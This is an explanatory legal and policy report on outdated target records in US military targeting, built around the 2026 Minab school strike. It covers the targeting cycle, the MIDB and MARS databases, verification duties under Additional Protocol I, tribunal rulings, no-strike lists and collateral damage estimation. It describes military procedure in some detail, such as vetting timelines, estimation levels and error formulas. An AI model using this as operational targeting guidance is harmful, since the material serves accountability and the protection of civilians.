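# Outdated target databases and the duty to verify targets when AI speeds up military targeting

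## How do armed forces record possible targets, and how do the records go out of date?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. US target data still listed the building as part of a naval base, even though a fence built sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated the two, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

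In peacetime, the intelligence staffs of armed forces keep files on the airfields, barracks, depots and radar stations of countries they may one day fight. The basic unit of such a file is the target record, a database entry that gives a place's location, function and status as a possible military target. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a target list that the United States has compiled over decades. Buildings can change considerably in that time.

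### From first sighting to attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) contains the US doctrine for targeting and divides the work into six phases, known together as the joint targeting cycle:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance on targets.
2. Staffs develop targets and rank them.
3. Specialists compare the available weapons and other means, and estimate their effects, including harm to civilians.
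4. The commander approves the ranked list, and planners assign forces to it.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Staffs assess the results and may recommend another attack.

Records matter most in phase 2, target development, though the phases can overlap. Target development is the staff work that turns a place into an approved target, which includes identifying the place's function and confirming that forces may lawfully attack it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) give the detailed rules and a sample file on a communications relay centre in an invented "Country X", which can be used to follow one fixed site through the system.

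The first step is to create a database entry. One intelligence organisation has authority over the records for a given subject, and only its accounts can create, change or delete entries in the controlled part of the database. Other analysts have to send it a nomination or a change request. The responsible organisation gives the relay centre an identifier, a string of letters and digits to which analysts attach everything they later write about the site. It also assigns a category code for the centre's main function, coordinates taken from imagery, and an outline of the facility. A facility can be a single building. The wider base is an "installation", a group of related facilities, so it can stay military while the use of one building inside its old perimeter changes.

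A command with plans for Country X then nominates the centre as a target. Its targeting staff describe what the site does for the enemy and what its loss would mean. In the sample, early-warning capability would drop by 15 per cent and repairs would take three to six weeks. The staff also list their sources and note nearby places that an attack might damage, such as a mosque 432 feet away.

Next, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency vet the file by voting on whether the evidence supports the target's function as recorded in the database. Each agency can concur, concur with comments, disagree or, if it has no relevant expertise or intelligence, abstain. The agencies normally have ten working days to vet a batch of about 20 targets, or 48 hours if a command can justify the urgency. In the sample, the CIA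 and the DIA concur and the National Security Agency abstains. The geospatial agency concurs but asks the staff to relabel an "unidentified area" on a graphic as a recreation area. The graphic dates from July 2008, almost four years before the vote in April 2012.

Commanders may skip vetting, though the 2016 standards advise against it and warn that doing so may significantly increase operational risk. Two years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff described vetting as optional and argued against applying it to every target, because that would overstretch the agencies. They recommended it for places that a commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may serve both civilian and military purposes. This is a sensible way to ration analysts' time, but it can leave outdated records unchecked. If the database labels a building as part of a naval base, the building does not look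 like a doubtful case, so a commander has little reason to request vetting.

To validate the target, a legal adviser then assesses it against the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a senior officer decides whether to add it to the target list. At this point the relay centre is valid for planning only. Before anyone may attack it, a subordinate command must nominate it again for a particular period of operations, staffs must rank it against other targets, and the commander must approve the ranked list. Meanwhile, weapons specialists choose the aim points and calculate which weapon, and how many, would do the intended damage. Orders then go to the ships or aircraft.

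### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The relay centre is a deliberate target, meaning one that planners know about and plan for in advance, usually a fixed site. A dynamic target is one that forces strike at short notice after they find it, or its circumstances change, during operations. A mobile missile launcher is a typical example. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour with both, but accept that staffs may know less about a dynamic target when they attack it.

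Old records are mainly a danger with deliberate targets, because the staff may have finished most of the work years before the strike. Reviewers look at these targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours, according to Albergotti, but they start from a file that has already passed every earlier step. A known site that did not make the day's list can also become a dynamic target if priorities change, and the staff then has to deal with an old record on a short deadline.

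### How the rules keep records up to date

Data currency means how recently someone checked a record against the real world. It is separate from the precision of the coordinates and is hard to determine from a file. Under the 2016 standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each text entry carries a "date of last information", defined as the date someone created or revised the entry. An analyst who rewrites a description today from a five-year-old photograph therefore produces an entry with today's date.

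One of the standards' two main protections against outdated records is a time limit. Each joint force must set a maximum age for the intelligence on its listed targets, and a target whose intelligence is older comes off the list. The staff should have the target vetted and validated again before putting it back. The standards do not specify the maximum age, so a command can choose a strict or loose limit.

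The other protection is monitoring, which means that staffs should continually watch listed targets and update their records with the latest intelligence. They should re-vet a target, which means checking its record again against current intelligence before using it, only if someone has observed a significant change in what the target does. A change that nobody notices triggers no re-vetting, so staffs have to rely on the time limit to catch it. Under another rule, commands should review the target lists of their war plans at least every three years, but this need not involve a fresh look at every building on a list.

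### MIDB and its replacement

The records are kept in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which is managed by the DIA, the Pentagon's agency for intelligence on foreign militaries. MIDB is the national database of finished intelligence from the DIA and other producers. It holds descriptions of foreign facilities, target lists, the agencies' vetting votes, aim points and the no-strike list of protected places. Staffs take much of the material in their target folders from MIDB, so an error in it can be copied into many files.

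C4ISRNET's *The Department of Defense is going to MARS just not that one* (2018) reported that defence leaders were already calling MIDB insufficient after about 20 years in use. A year later, the DIA still relied on physical servers spread over several networks and on manual data entry, according to Route Fifty's *DIA preps for next-gen data environment* (2019). Manual entry makes it harder to keep records current because every correction takes an analyst's time, and the volume of incoming intelligence keeps growing.

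MIDB's replacement is the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS. It uses cloud computing and machine learning to take in far more information and automate much of the data entry. The DIA released a second early version in 2021 and wanted the system to connect pieces of intelligence that analysts were not connecting, according to C4ISRNET's *Defense Intelligence Agency continues progress on MARS database* (2021). The changeover is slow partly because hundreds of other applications depend on MIDB's data. Engineers therefore built the core of MARS to run alongside the old database, as OODA Loop's *Updating Defense Intelligence Agency's Data Base* explains. Katherine Bukolt, who heads the MARS programme office, expected full capability in early 2026, after which the DIA would retire MIDB, according to Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full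 Operational Capability*. Her forecast put the changeover in roughly the same months as the start of the war with Iran.

Officials have been much more open about the age of the software than about the age of the records. None of these accounts includes figures for how many entries are waiting for a check or how long ago an analyst last looked at the average site, so outsiders cannot tell whether the outdated Minab entry was rare or typical. If the DIA copies an outdated entry from MIDB into the new database, MARS, the entry stays outdated until a person or program compares it with the site.

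### Three kinds of error

A record can go wrong in different ways. Suppose the coordinates for the relay centre are off by 432 feet. The record describes a real military site, but the missile lands on the mosque. The US system guards closely against such location errors. Only certified analysts may enter precise aim points. If one turns out to be wrong, the rules of the Joint Chiefs of Staff require staff to delete it, not edit it, and create a new one with a new identifier.

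A record can give the right coordinates but the wrong function from the start, for example if an analyst mistook a civilian television mast for a military relay. Vetting exists largely to catch this kind of mistake, by having other agencies check the original judgement against their own sources.

In the last case, the analyst was right when the record was made. The site was a military relay then, but the army later moved out and a telephone company moved in. The entry is now a stale record, meaning a target record that was once correct but no longer matches what is at the place. A reviewer who reads the file will still find good sources for every statement in it, but those sources describe the site as it was in an earlier year.

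### Why a change of function is hard to notice

A target record can be out of date even when its coordinates are correct. When an army leaves a barracks, the building stays where it was, so every check on its location still passes. Coordinates that a certified analyst has measured in three dimensions are the product of careful work, but they don't show who is inside. A precise weapon makes the outcome worse because it will reliably hit a building the army has left.

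The visible signs of a change can also be small, such as a new wall or a separate entrance, and may not mean much to someone who sees only the latest satellite photograph. Albergotti reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared new images with old ones. Software can make that comparison pixel by pixel and is the best tool for finding subtle changes, but reviewers usually ask for it only after they have noticed an anomaly.

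Records can also go out of date because no one is reviewing them. US intelligence organisations divide their analytical work according to national priorities, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the agencies' capacity to vet targets is limited. Analysts will probably review sites in low-priority countries less often, along with minor sites in high-priority ones. A crisis brings more attention, but it may come too late to update the records. The 2016 standards assume that routine intelligence production may be suspended or delayed during a crisis, which is when commands want their old entries to be up to date.

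Even when an analyst spots a change, the correction has to reach the right database. In MIDB, the analyst is supposed to send a change request to the organisation responsible for the entry. This keeps careless edits out, but it also means that a correction can exist somewhere in the intelligence system without changing the official record. For example, according to a summary reposted by E. Pluribus Unum (2026) in *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*, Bloomberg reported that an analyst recorded in 2019 that the site at Minab was a school, but used a tool with no connection to the official database. Bloomberg's sources said that at least two databases for analysts' remarks on imagery lacked that connection.

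The later checks do not necessarily help, because they draw on the same entry. If a school is still listed as a naval facility, a lawyer may correctly advise that forces can attack a naval facility without knowing that it is now a school. Just Security argues that in the Minab case, a legal review based on the outdated classification would not have revealed the basic error. Even if several people approve a target in good faith, their approvals amount to a single check if they all take its function from the same database entry.

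### AI decision-support systems

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to find, combine, rank or summarise information for people who decide on attacks. Examples include a program that picks out vehicles in satellite images, one that condenses intelligence reports, and a larger platform such as the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to manage targets and plan strikes. The definition excludes weapons that select and attack targets on their own. How such a system handles an old record depends on its inputs and its task. If it ranks a site using an outdated function code from the database, it passes on the error faster than a human staff could. If it also compares the code with recent imagery or public information about the place, it could flag the mismatch for a person to check.

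## What does the law require an attacker to verify, and when?

Whether an attacker may rely on an old target record depends mainly on Articles 52 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the text as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Article 52 limits what forces may attack, and Article 57 lists the precautions they must take, including verifying the target. Neither sets a maximum age for the information used in an attack.

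### When a building is a lawful target

Under Article 52(2), a building is a military objective only if it passes two tests. Its nature, location, purpose or use must "make an effective contribution to military action", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". All other objects are civilian, and forces may not attack them. Both tests depend on the facts at the time of the attack. If a navy used a building in 2012 but only a school occupies it in 2026, the building is a civilian object in 2026, even if its database entry was once accurate.

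Some of these grounds last longer than others. Lawyers generally take "nature" to mean an object's built-in military character, "purpose" its intended future use, and "use" its current function. A missile silo will probably still be a silo in ten years, but an office block on a base is a target mainly because of the people who work there, and they can move out in a week. Records of ordinary buildings are therefore likely to become outdated sooner than records of purpose-built military works, and a single age limit for a whole target list would not account for this.

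The tests also apply to each object individually. Planners often treat a compact barracks as a single objective, which is reasonable while it functions as one but hard to defend once a wall and separate entrances divide off part of the site. After that, a recent photograph of patrol boats at the pier shows that the base is still active, but not how the building on the other side of the wall is used.

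Article 52(3) of the treaty applies to places normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as places of worship, homes and schools. If an attacker is in doubt about whether such a place is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

### Who must check, and at what point

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects during military operations. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not otherwise prohibit attacking it. They must choose weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. They must also abandon the plan if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

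The duty to verify covers both planning an attack and deciding on it, so it applies to the officer who prepares a strike months ahead and to the commander who approves it on the day. The officer's check helps the commander, but it describes the site as it was months earlier. If the site could have changed since then, the commander still has to ask whether another check is feasible.

Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military. The treaty does not limit this duty to planners, so it can also apply to a pilot or a ship's crew. The duty is a weak protection against outdated records, though, because it depends on someone learning something new about the target, which won't happen if nobody looks at it again.

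Two further provisions matter for a case like Minab. Article 49(3) applies these rules to attacks from the sea against targets on land, including cruise missiles launched from ships. Article 58 requires the defending side, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas and civilians away from military objectives. A government that leaves a school beside a naval base may breach that duty, but under Article 51(8) the attacker must still take the precautions Article 57 requires.

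### Who is bound

According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. The treaty itself therefore did not bind them when they went to war in 2026.

The duty to verify targets is also part of customary law, which binds even states that never joined the relevant treaty. A rule becomes customary when states generally follow it and accept it as law. *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, concludes from state practice that the duties of constant care and all feasible precautions are customary (Rule 15). The same study lists the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets as Rule 16 and the duty to cancel or suspend an attack as Rule 19. Human Rights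 Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the verification and cancellation duties as customary law that applied to the war with Iran.

The United States accepts the general rule on precautions as customary law (Kumar, 2026, *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*), but it words the rule differently. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, its main legal guidance for US forces, refers to "feasible precautions" where Article 57 has "everything feasible" and "all feasible precautions". Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Richard Durbin complained in 2023 that leaving out "all" dangerously lowered the standard, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. US military lawyers describe the standard as due regard or diligence, with no absolute requirement to do everything possible. The wording may make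 little practical difference to an easy and obvious check, such as looking at a recent photograph, because a diligent officer would make it under either version.

### What "feasible" means

Feasible precautions are usually defined as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, traces the wording in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). It matches, word for word, a statement that Britain made when it ratified the Protocol. The same definition appears in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on mines and booby traps that the United States ratified in 1999, and the Pentagon now uses it in the Manual.

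This definition leaves room for dispute. In its online casebook, the ICRC acknowledges that the meaning of the precautions is often controversial, mainly because people disagree about which ones are feasible. It lists the importance and urgency of destroying the target among the factors that may affect feasibility. Urgency can therefore justify fewer checks, but it has to come from the military situation. For example, a warehouse that will still be there next week is rarely an urgent target unless its contents make it one.

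Since July 2023 the Manual has also included examples of feasible precautions for verifying a target. Staff can review how accurate and reliable their information is, compare the location with no-strike lists, gather more information, such as through aerial surveillance, and confirm during the attack that they have the intended target. The example most relevant to old records is reviewing previously approved targets "at reasonable intervals" and when new information or changing circumstances warrant it. The Pentagon suggests that reviewers ask whether enemy forces still use the object for military purposes.

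The Joint Chiefs of Staff's re-vetting rule depends on someone noticing a change, whereas the Manual's example gives staffs a reason to check even when nobody has noticed one. But the example only illustrates what may be feasible, and the Pentagon has not defined a reasonable interval.

Lawyers also differ over what information an attacker has to consider. Under the Manual, decision-makers act on the information "available" to them at the time. Boothby argues that international law requires them to consider all relevant information that is *reasonably* available. If a school has a public website that no one on the targeting staff has looked up, Boothby's reading would count it as part of the commander's information as long as a search was practicable, while a narrow reading would not. His reading fits the rest of the Manual better, because a duty to gather more information would be pointless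 if "available" meant only what was already in the file.

What is feasible also depends on who is acting. An officer on a night shift may be unable to order a satellite pass, while a senior commander could have arranged regular passes months before. Kumar cites commentators who conclude that the duty to obtain information can therefore extend up the chain of command, potentially to the highest levels. She adds that Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands read the rules as requiring attackers to have accurate intelligence about where protected places are and how local civilians live before they attack.

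### The 2023 change on civilian status

The Manual's rule on doubt has changed more than its rule on feasibility. From 2015 to 2023, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix military and civilian sites. In 2022, after years of criticism from academics and members of Congress, the department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, promised a review.

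The Department of Defense released the revised Manual on 31 July 2023. Its announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, described a "legal duty" to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. For example, an attacker must presume that a school is a civilian object unless information evaluated in good faith indicates otherwise. Kumar still treated the revised Manual as current in April 2026.

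Some military lawyers disliked the change. Dunlap (2023), in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters*, warned that it could put civilians and warfighters at risk. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in another article in the Articles of War series, pointed out that the new presumption is broader than the one in Article 52(3) of the Protocol. The Protocol's presumption applies only once doubt exists, whereas US commanders are now supposed to start by treating everything as protected.

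Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, doubts that the change will make much difference. Commanders must now presume that an object is protected, where before they presumed nothing, but as far as she can tell they still need the same information to show that it is military. She allows that the new starting point may affect how people think. She also notes that the United States had already accepted the presumption for objects when it ratified the treaty on mines and booby traps, and that an Army handbook applied it as a matter of practice.

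Voss's scepticism seems right for stale records. A database entry that labels a building as part of a naval base is information indicating a military objective, so it overcomes the US presumption. It also prevents the Protocol's presumption from arising, because an officer who trusts the entry has no doubt to resolve. Either presumption helps only if the officer treats the entry's age as a reason to doubt it. Otherwise, the protection has to come from the duty to verify.

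### How much certainty does an attacker need?

No treaty says what percentage of certainty an attacker needs about a target. In the Manual, the Pentagon rejects any fixed standard of evidence and requires professional judgement and an honest and genuine belief that the target is military. Relevant circumstances include the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage. Commanders may not attack on speculation alone, but they may attack with "some doubt" if they have acted in good faith and taken feasible precautions to verify the target.

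Voss reads this as a requirement that the belief be both honest and reasonable, with the acceptable amount of doubt varying from case to case. She reports that the law professor Geoffrey Corn sees room for other interpretations, including a purely subjective one that requires only honesty. The subjective standard would be a poor safeguard against outdated target records, because officers who approve a strike based on such a record usually believe it is correct.

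States that accept the Protocol's presumption disagree about when it applies. Britain holds that only substantial doubt triggers it, so a British commander can attack despite some lesser doubt. US policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active war zones once set a stricter standard, "near certainty", which many people regarded as much more than the law required. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* argues that the law alone may require nearly as much in the same situations, which makes sense if more time and less danger to one's own troops allow more checking.

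A former military lawyer, writing in the same Articles of War series, makes the fair complaint that it is unthinkable to tell a commander to presume civilian status in case of doubt without being able to say how much certainty would overcome the presumption. The lawyer notes that some doubt is almost always present in targeting.

It may be impossible to give a general number for how sure an attacker must be, but the attacker first has to remove whatever doubt feasible checks can remove. How much doubt is tolerable matters only after that. Suppose an officer is 90 per cent sure that a building is still a barracks, and a photograph from last week would settle the matter. The officer should get the photograph. Lawyers need to agree on whether 90 per cent is enough only if the check isn't feasible, for example because clouds have covered the site for a month and the attack can't wait.

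### Does an honest mistake breach the rule?

There are two main views on whether forces break the law when they attack a school that they sincerely took for a military building. On the objective view, the attack breaches the rule of distinction, which limits attacks to military targets, because the building was in fact civilian. The attackers' belief affects only how much blame they bear. On the other view, which the United States broadly takes, commanders are judged by what they believed reasonably and in good faith from the information they had, so a reasonable mistake is not a breach.

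A good argument for the second view is that commanders can't act on facts no one could have known, and a rule they could break through bad luck alone would give them little guidance. The objective view takes better account of the victims' position and makes it harder for a state to avoid responsibility by blaming its own poor records.

The two views often lead to the same result when the target record is out of date. Just Security's analysis of the Minab strike treats a failure to take reasonable verification measures as a separate breach of Article 57, whatever one concludes about distinction. A mistake is also hard to call reasonable if a feasible check would have prevented it. The choice between the views matters most when the staff did everything practicable and still got the target wrong, for example because the enemy had moved civilians into a bunker the night before.

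Opinions differ on how readily outsiders should infer such a failure. Human Rights Watch concluded from the reported use of outdated data at Minab that the United States had violated the laws of war and could not call the strike a blameless mistake. In April 2026, more than 100 US-based international law experts said only that the strike "likely" violated those laws. By contrast, the Pentagon holds in the Manual that mistakes or accidents that cause civilian casualties do not by themselves violate the duty to take precautions. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, likewise cautions that military action close to civilians does not prove a failure of precautions, because the duties depend on context.

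The Pentagon and Nasu are right that a bad outcome alone is not enough evidence of a violation. But the case against the Minab strike also rests on claims that the target data was old and that someone could easily have checked it. If the investigation confirms both, the most natural conclusion is that the attacker breached the duty to verify. A war crime would be harder to establish because it also requires individual fault.

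### What tribunals have required

International tribunals have rarely ruled on target verification. The available decisions don't concern outdated databases, but they help show what the duty includes.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. In its 2003 judgment, the trial chamber held that distinguishing civilians from military targets requires those who plan or launch an attack to take all feasible precautions to verify their targets. It also held that forces may not attack an object unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the object is contributing to military action. This supports requiring an attacker's belief to be reasonable, not just honest. But the case was about sniping and shelling, and the judges were deciding one man's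 criminal guilt, so the judgment offers little guidance on how staffs should maintain their target files.

A committee that advised the ICTY's prosecutor in 2000 on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia gave more useful guidance. In paragraph 29 of its report, the committee called the duty to do everything feasible high but not absolute. It said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about potential targets, and must direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly during operations. For outdated records, this is the most important statement in the case material because it makes the intelligence system itself part of the precautions, so a commander could not meet the duty just by reading the file carefully.

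The same paragraph also helps attackers. The committee allowed commanders and aircrews some discretion over which resources to use, and reasoned that a few failures do not necessarily show that precautions are inadequate if those precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases. This reasoning is sensible for isolated errors, but less persuasive when the errors have a common cause that the force knows about, such as a database with no reliable process for removing old entries. The report does not bind courts because it was advice to a prosecutor, not a judgment.

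On 5 June 1998 Eritrean aircraft attacked the Ethiopian town of Mekele. Cluster bombs fell in the neighbourhood of the Ayder school and killed more than 50 civilians, including schoolchildren. Eritrea said it had been aiming at the airport, a lawful target. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which decided claims between the two countries after their war of 1998 to 2000, was not persuaded that Eritrea had deliberately attacked civilians. In 2004 it still held Eritrea liable as a state for failing to take all feasible precautions to prevent two of its aircraft from dropping bombs near the school.

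In reaching this decision, the commission accepted that Eritrea had to use inexperienced people and that the law does not require the impossible. But besides the pilots' conduct, it examined how the mission was prepared, including the limited experience of those who programmed the aircraft's computers, and what Eritrea did afterwards. The commission relied on customary law because Eritrea was not a party to Additional Protocol I.

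The Ayder bombs missed their intended target, whereas a missile guided by a stale record hits the place that planners chose. The award is therefore only an analogy, but a fairly strong one on two points. A state can be liable without intending to harm civilians, and a tribunal can find the failure in the preparation instead of the final act. Failing to recheck an outdated entry at any point in target development is also a failure of preparation.

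### How old may the information be?

An age limit for target data has to be worked out from what attackers must establish, which under Article 52(2) is the object's status at the time of the attack. A 2012 report is direct evidence only of what was there in 2012. To use it in 2026, an attacker has to assume that nothing relevant has changed, and that assumption becomes weaker with time.

Suppose that each year 1 per cent of the buildings on a target list change from military to civilian use. This rate is invented, and real rates will vary by country and type of building. After ten years without a check, roughly one record in ten would be out of date (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10). If someone had checked every building within the past year, no more than about one in a hundred would be.

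Attackers have to weigh the chance of a change, the difficulty of checking and the harm an error would cause, rather than treat either figure as a legal cut-off. What they must verify, and when, therefore depends on the target.

When planners have known about a fixed site for years, the law gives them very little room to rely on data they could have updated. The site can't move while analysts look at it again, and delay usually does little harm. Just Security argues that "feasible" requires target data to be at least reasonably current, and that data several years old is hard to reconcile with the rule if the site is fixed, accessible to surveillance and visibly changed in unclassified imagery. Kumar similarly suggests that any reasonable commander would require regular updates of satellite imagery. In practice, staff should check how the site is being used after it becomes a serious candidate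 for attack, and check again if enough time passes before the strike for that use to change. An ordinary building probably needs a new check after weeks or a few months, though a hardened silo could safely go longer.

It is less clear how far this duty applies in peacetime. Article 57 governs military operations in an armed conflict, and it is hard to read it as requiring forces to keep every file on every foreign country up to date. But forces plan the opening strikes of a war before it begins, and the duty to verify applies to those who plan an attack. If a staff preparing such strikes had weeks to improve its records, it can't reasonably treat their condition on the first morning as beyond its control.

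A US command that uses target intelligence older than its own rules allow does not automatically break international law, because states may adopt stricter policies than the law demands. But the command would find it harder to argue that checking the intelligence was impracticable, since it had planned to do so.

Before striking a site near civilians, an attacker needs two kinds of current information. The first is whether the building is still military. Under the Manual, the risk to civilians from a wrong decision bears on how much checking is reasonable, so a record that might be enough for an isolated depot should prompt another look if the depot stands next to homes. The second is who will be there during the strike, which attackers need to know to estimate civilian harm. This information goes out of date much faster. A month-old photograph may be good evidence that a building is a barracks,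 but it is weak evidence of whether the street outside will be full of children at ten in the morning. For that, planners need recent observation of daily routines and a check of the calendar. The Minab strike, for example, took place on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran.

A fleeting target, such as a mobile missile launcher, allows fewer checks but requires the newest information. While a drone crew is watching the launcher, the crew's information is seconds old, and the law does not require them to wait ten days for intelligence agencies to vote on the target. Once the launcher has been out of view for half an hour, the last sighting is weak evidence of where it is. Even when there is no time for slower checks, the crew may have time to quickly check the target against a no-strike list.

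This latitude depends on the target, not on the procedure the staff uses. When a commander adds a long-known building to the day's strikes at short notice, US doctrine may class it as a dynamic target. But the building will stay where it is, so the staff usually still has time to get a current picture unless something inside is about to move or be used.

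## How does a no-strike list work, and why does it miss protected places?

A no-strike list is a register of places, such as hospitals, schools and embassies, that a force may not attack unless they lose their protection. Staffs can often check a target against the list when they have no time for slower checks, but this works only if the place is on the list, its entry is correct, and the people who fire have the list.

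The fullest public description of the US system is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Its first edition (2009) replaced two 2007 documents, one on no-strike policy and one on estimating civilian harm. According to Defense Daily, US Central Command has since used a later, classified edition, 3160.01C, so current practice may differ from the 2015 rules.

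### What goes on the list, and who puts it there

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide protected facilities into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, has ten groups: diplomatic missions; religious, cultural and historical sites; the premises of international and aid organisations; medical facilities, including military ones; civilian schools, universities and nurseries; refugee camps; prisons and prisoner-of-war camps; plants that could release toxic pollution; dams and dikes; and sites that support human spaceflight. Category II covers housing, meeting places such as stadiums and markets, public utilities, and food storage and processing.

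To start a no-strike list, a command searches MIDB, the database that also holds the target records, for the function codes of protected places. Civilian primary and secondary schools, for example, have the code 49610. This is quick, but it finds only the schools that analysts have already recorded as schools. If a school building's entry still has the code for a naval facility, the search leaves the building off the no-strike list, and the same error puts it on the target list.

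The command adds to this first draft using nominations, which can come from intelligence agencies, the armed services, allies and other government departments. The organisation responsible for that type of record checks that each nominated place has the right function code. One division of the DIA maintains the data on schools, embassies and religious sites, and the agency's medical intelligence centre maintains the data on hospitals. The regional command is responsible for the list, and its commander approves it. The commander should appoint a single coordinator, who must review the list frequently, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not specify how often.

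A protected place inside a military base should get its own entry and outline on the no-strike list. Staff must assume it still has its protected function unless they have confirmed otherwise. So a school at Minab could have qualified for the list even if no fence had ever separated it from the naval base, provided someone had identified it as a school.

### Restricted targets and lost protection

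The Joint Chiefs of Staff require commands to keep the no-strike list separate from the restricted target list, which contains lawful military targets. Commanders limit how their forces may attack these targets, usually for political, intelligence or environmental reasons or because of the danger to nearby civilians. For instance, a command might forbid its forces to bomb an enemy telephone exchange because its own analysts are listening to the calls.

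A place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, for example by storing weapons in a school. A hospital normally keeps its protection until the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the enemy has ignored it. To remove a place from the no-strike list, staff add a second record to MIDB with a "hostile" function code and leave the original code in place. They then move the site to the target list or the restricted target list and note the date and reason. Normally, only the regional commander or a chosen representative can approve the change. Forces don't have to wait for this process if they are taking fire from the site, or if they have confirmed intelligence of its military use and urgently need to strike.

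The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend periodic reviews after the change. If the site shows no sign of returning to its civilian function within 12 months, the command should seek to have the protected entry deleted, which leaves only the target record. Analysts are supposed to keep reviewing the deleted entry. If they don't, and the school reopens in month 14, the database will contain an outdated record of a weapons store and no record of the school.

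### How staff check a target against the list

Whenever a command changes its no-strike list, target list or restricted target list, staff must check the changed list against the other two for discrepancies. They must also check every dynamic target against the no-strike list, and check any target against the latest version of that list before an attack. Software can display the no-strike list as a map layer, so that an officer looking at the area sees a symbol over a listed hospital.

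Each line of the list must include the country, an identification number, the record's status, the function code, the name, the coordinates and the method used to measure them. It does not have to include the date when anyone last confirmed what was there.

### What collateral damage estimation adds

Collateral damage estimation is the procedure for predicting how much an attack will harm civilians and civilian property. In the US version, analysts answer five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there protected people or objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare them? If not, how many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure? And would that harm be excessive compared with the military gain, or require a more senior officer's approval?

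The analyst draws a line around the target and then a wider hazard area around that. The width of the hazard area depends on how far the weapon's effects reach and how far it may miss. Analysts calculate the total error by squaring the weapon's error and the error in the target's recorded position, adding the squares, and taking the square root. If 90 per cent of weapons land within 6 metres of the aim point, and the recorded position is within 8 metres of the true one 90 per cent of the time, the total error is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres.

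The analysis has five levels. At level 1, the analyst uses one large radius that covers nearly every non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. If no protected object lies inside it, the estimate is "low" and the work stops. Otherwise the analyst tries smaller radii for particular weapons, and then fuzes that make the warhead explode underground or inside the target. Through level 3, the hazard area ends where an unprotected person standing there would have a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds. At level 4, it ends where neighbouring buildings would suffer 1 per cent structural damage. If protected objects still lie within the hazard area, the analyst moves to level 5 and estimates casualties.

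Commands should use images no more than 90 days old for this work, though the commander can extend the limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change around the target. This limit is a specific number, whereas each force sets its own age limit for target intelligence. But it protects only the target's surroundings, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff add in a footnote that it does not require anyone to refresh the intelligence database.

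The procedure also largely takes the target's function as given. The damage analyst does not identify the target, but should confirm that someone else has, and must stop if nobody has. If a target has both military and civilian uses, the analysis has to go to level 5, and civilians inside count as potential casualties. A school listed as a barracks would not be analyzed this way, so a careful analyst could produce a "low" estimate for a building full of children. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

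For the same reason, a limit on expected casualties would not catch an outdated record. The 2015 rules refer to a "cutoff value", the number of expected civilian casualties above which an attack needs more senior approval. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon dropped the value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argues that a cutoff forces commanders to discuss what harm is acceptable, which is a good reason to have one. But if the casualty estimate for a misclassified school is close to zero, no cutoff will trigger that discussion.

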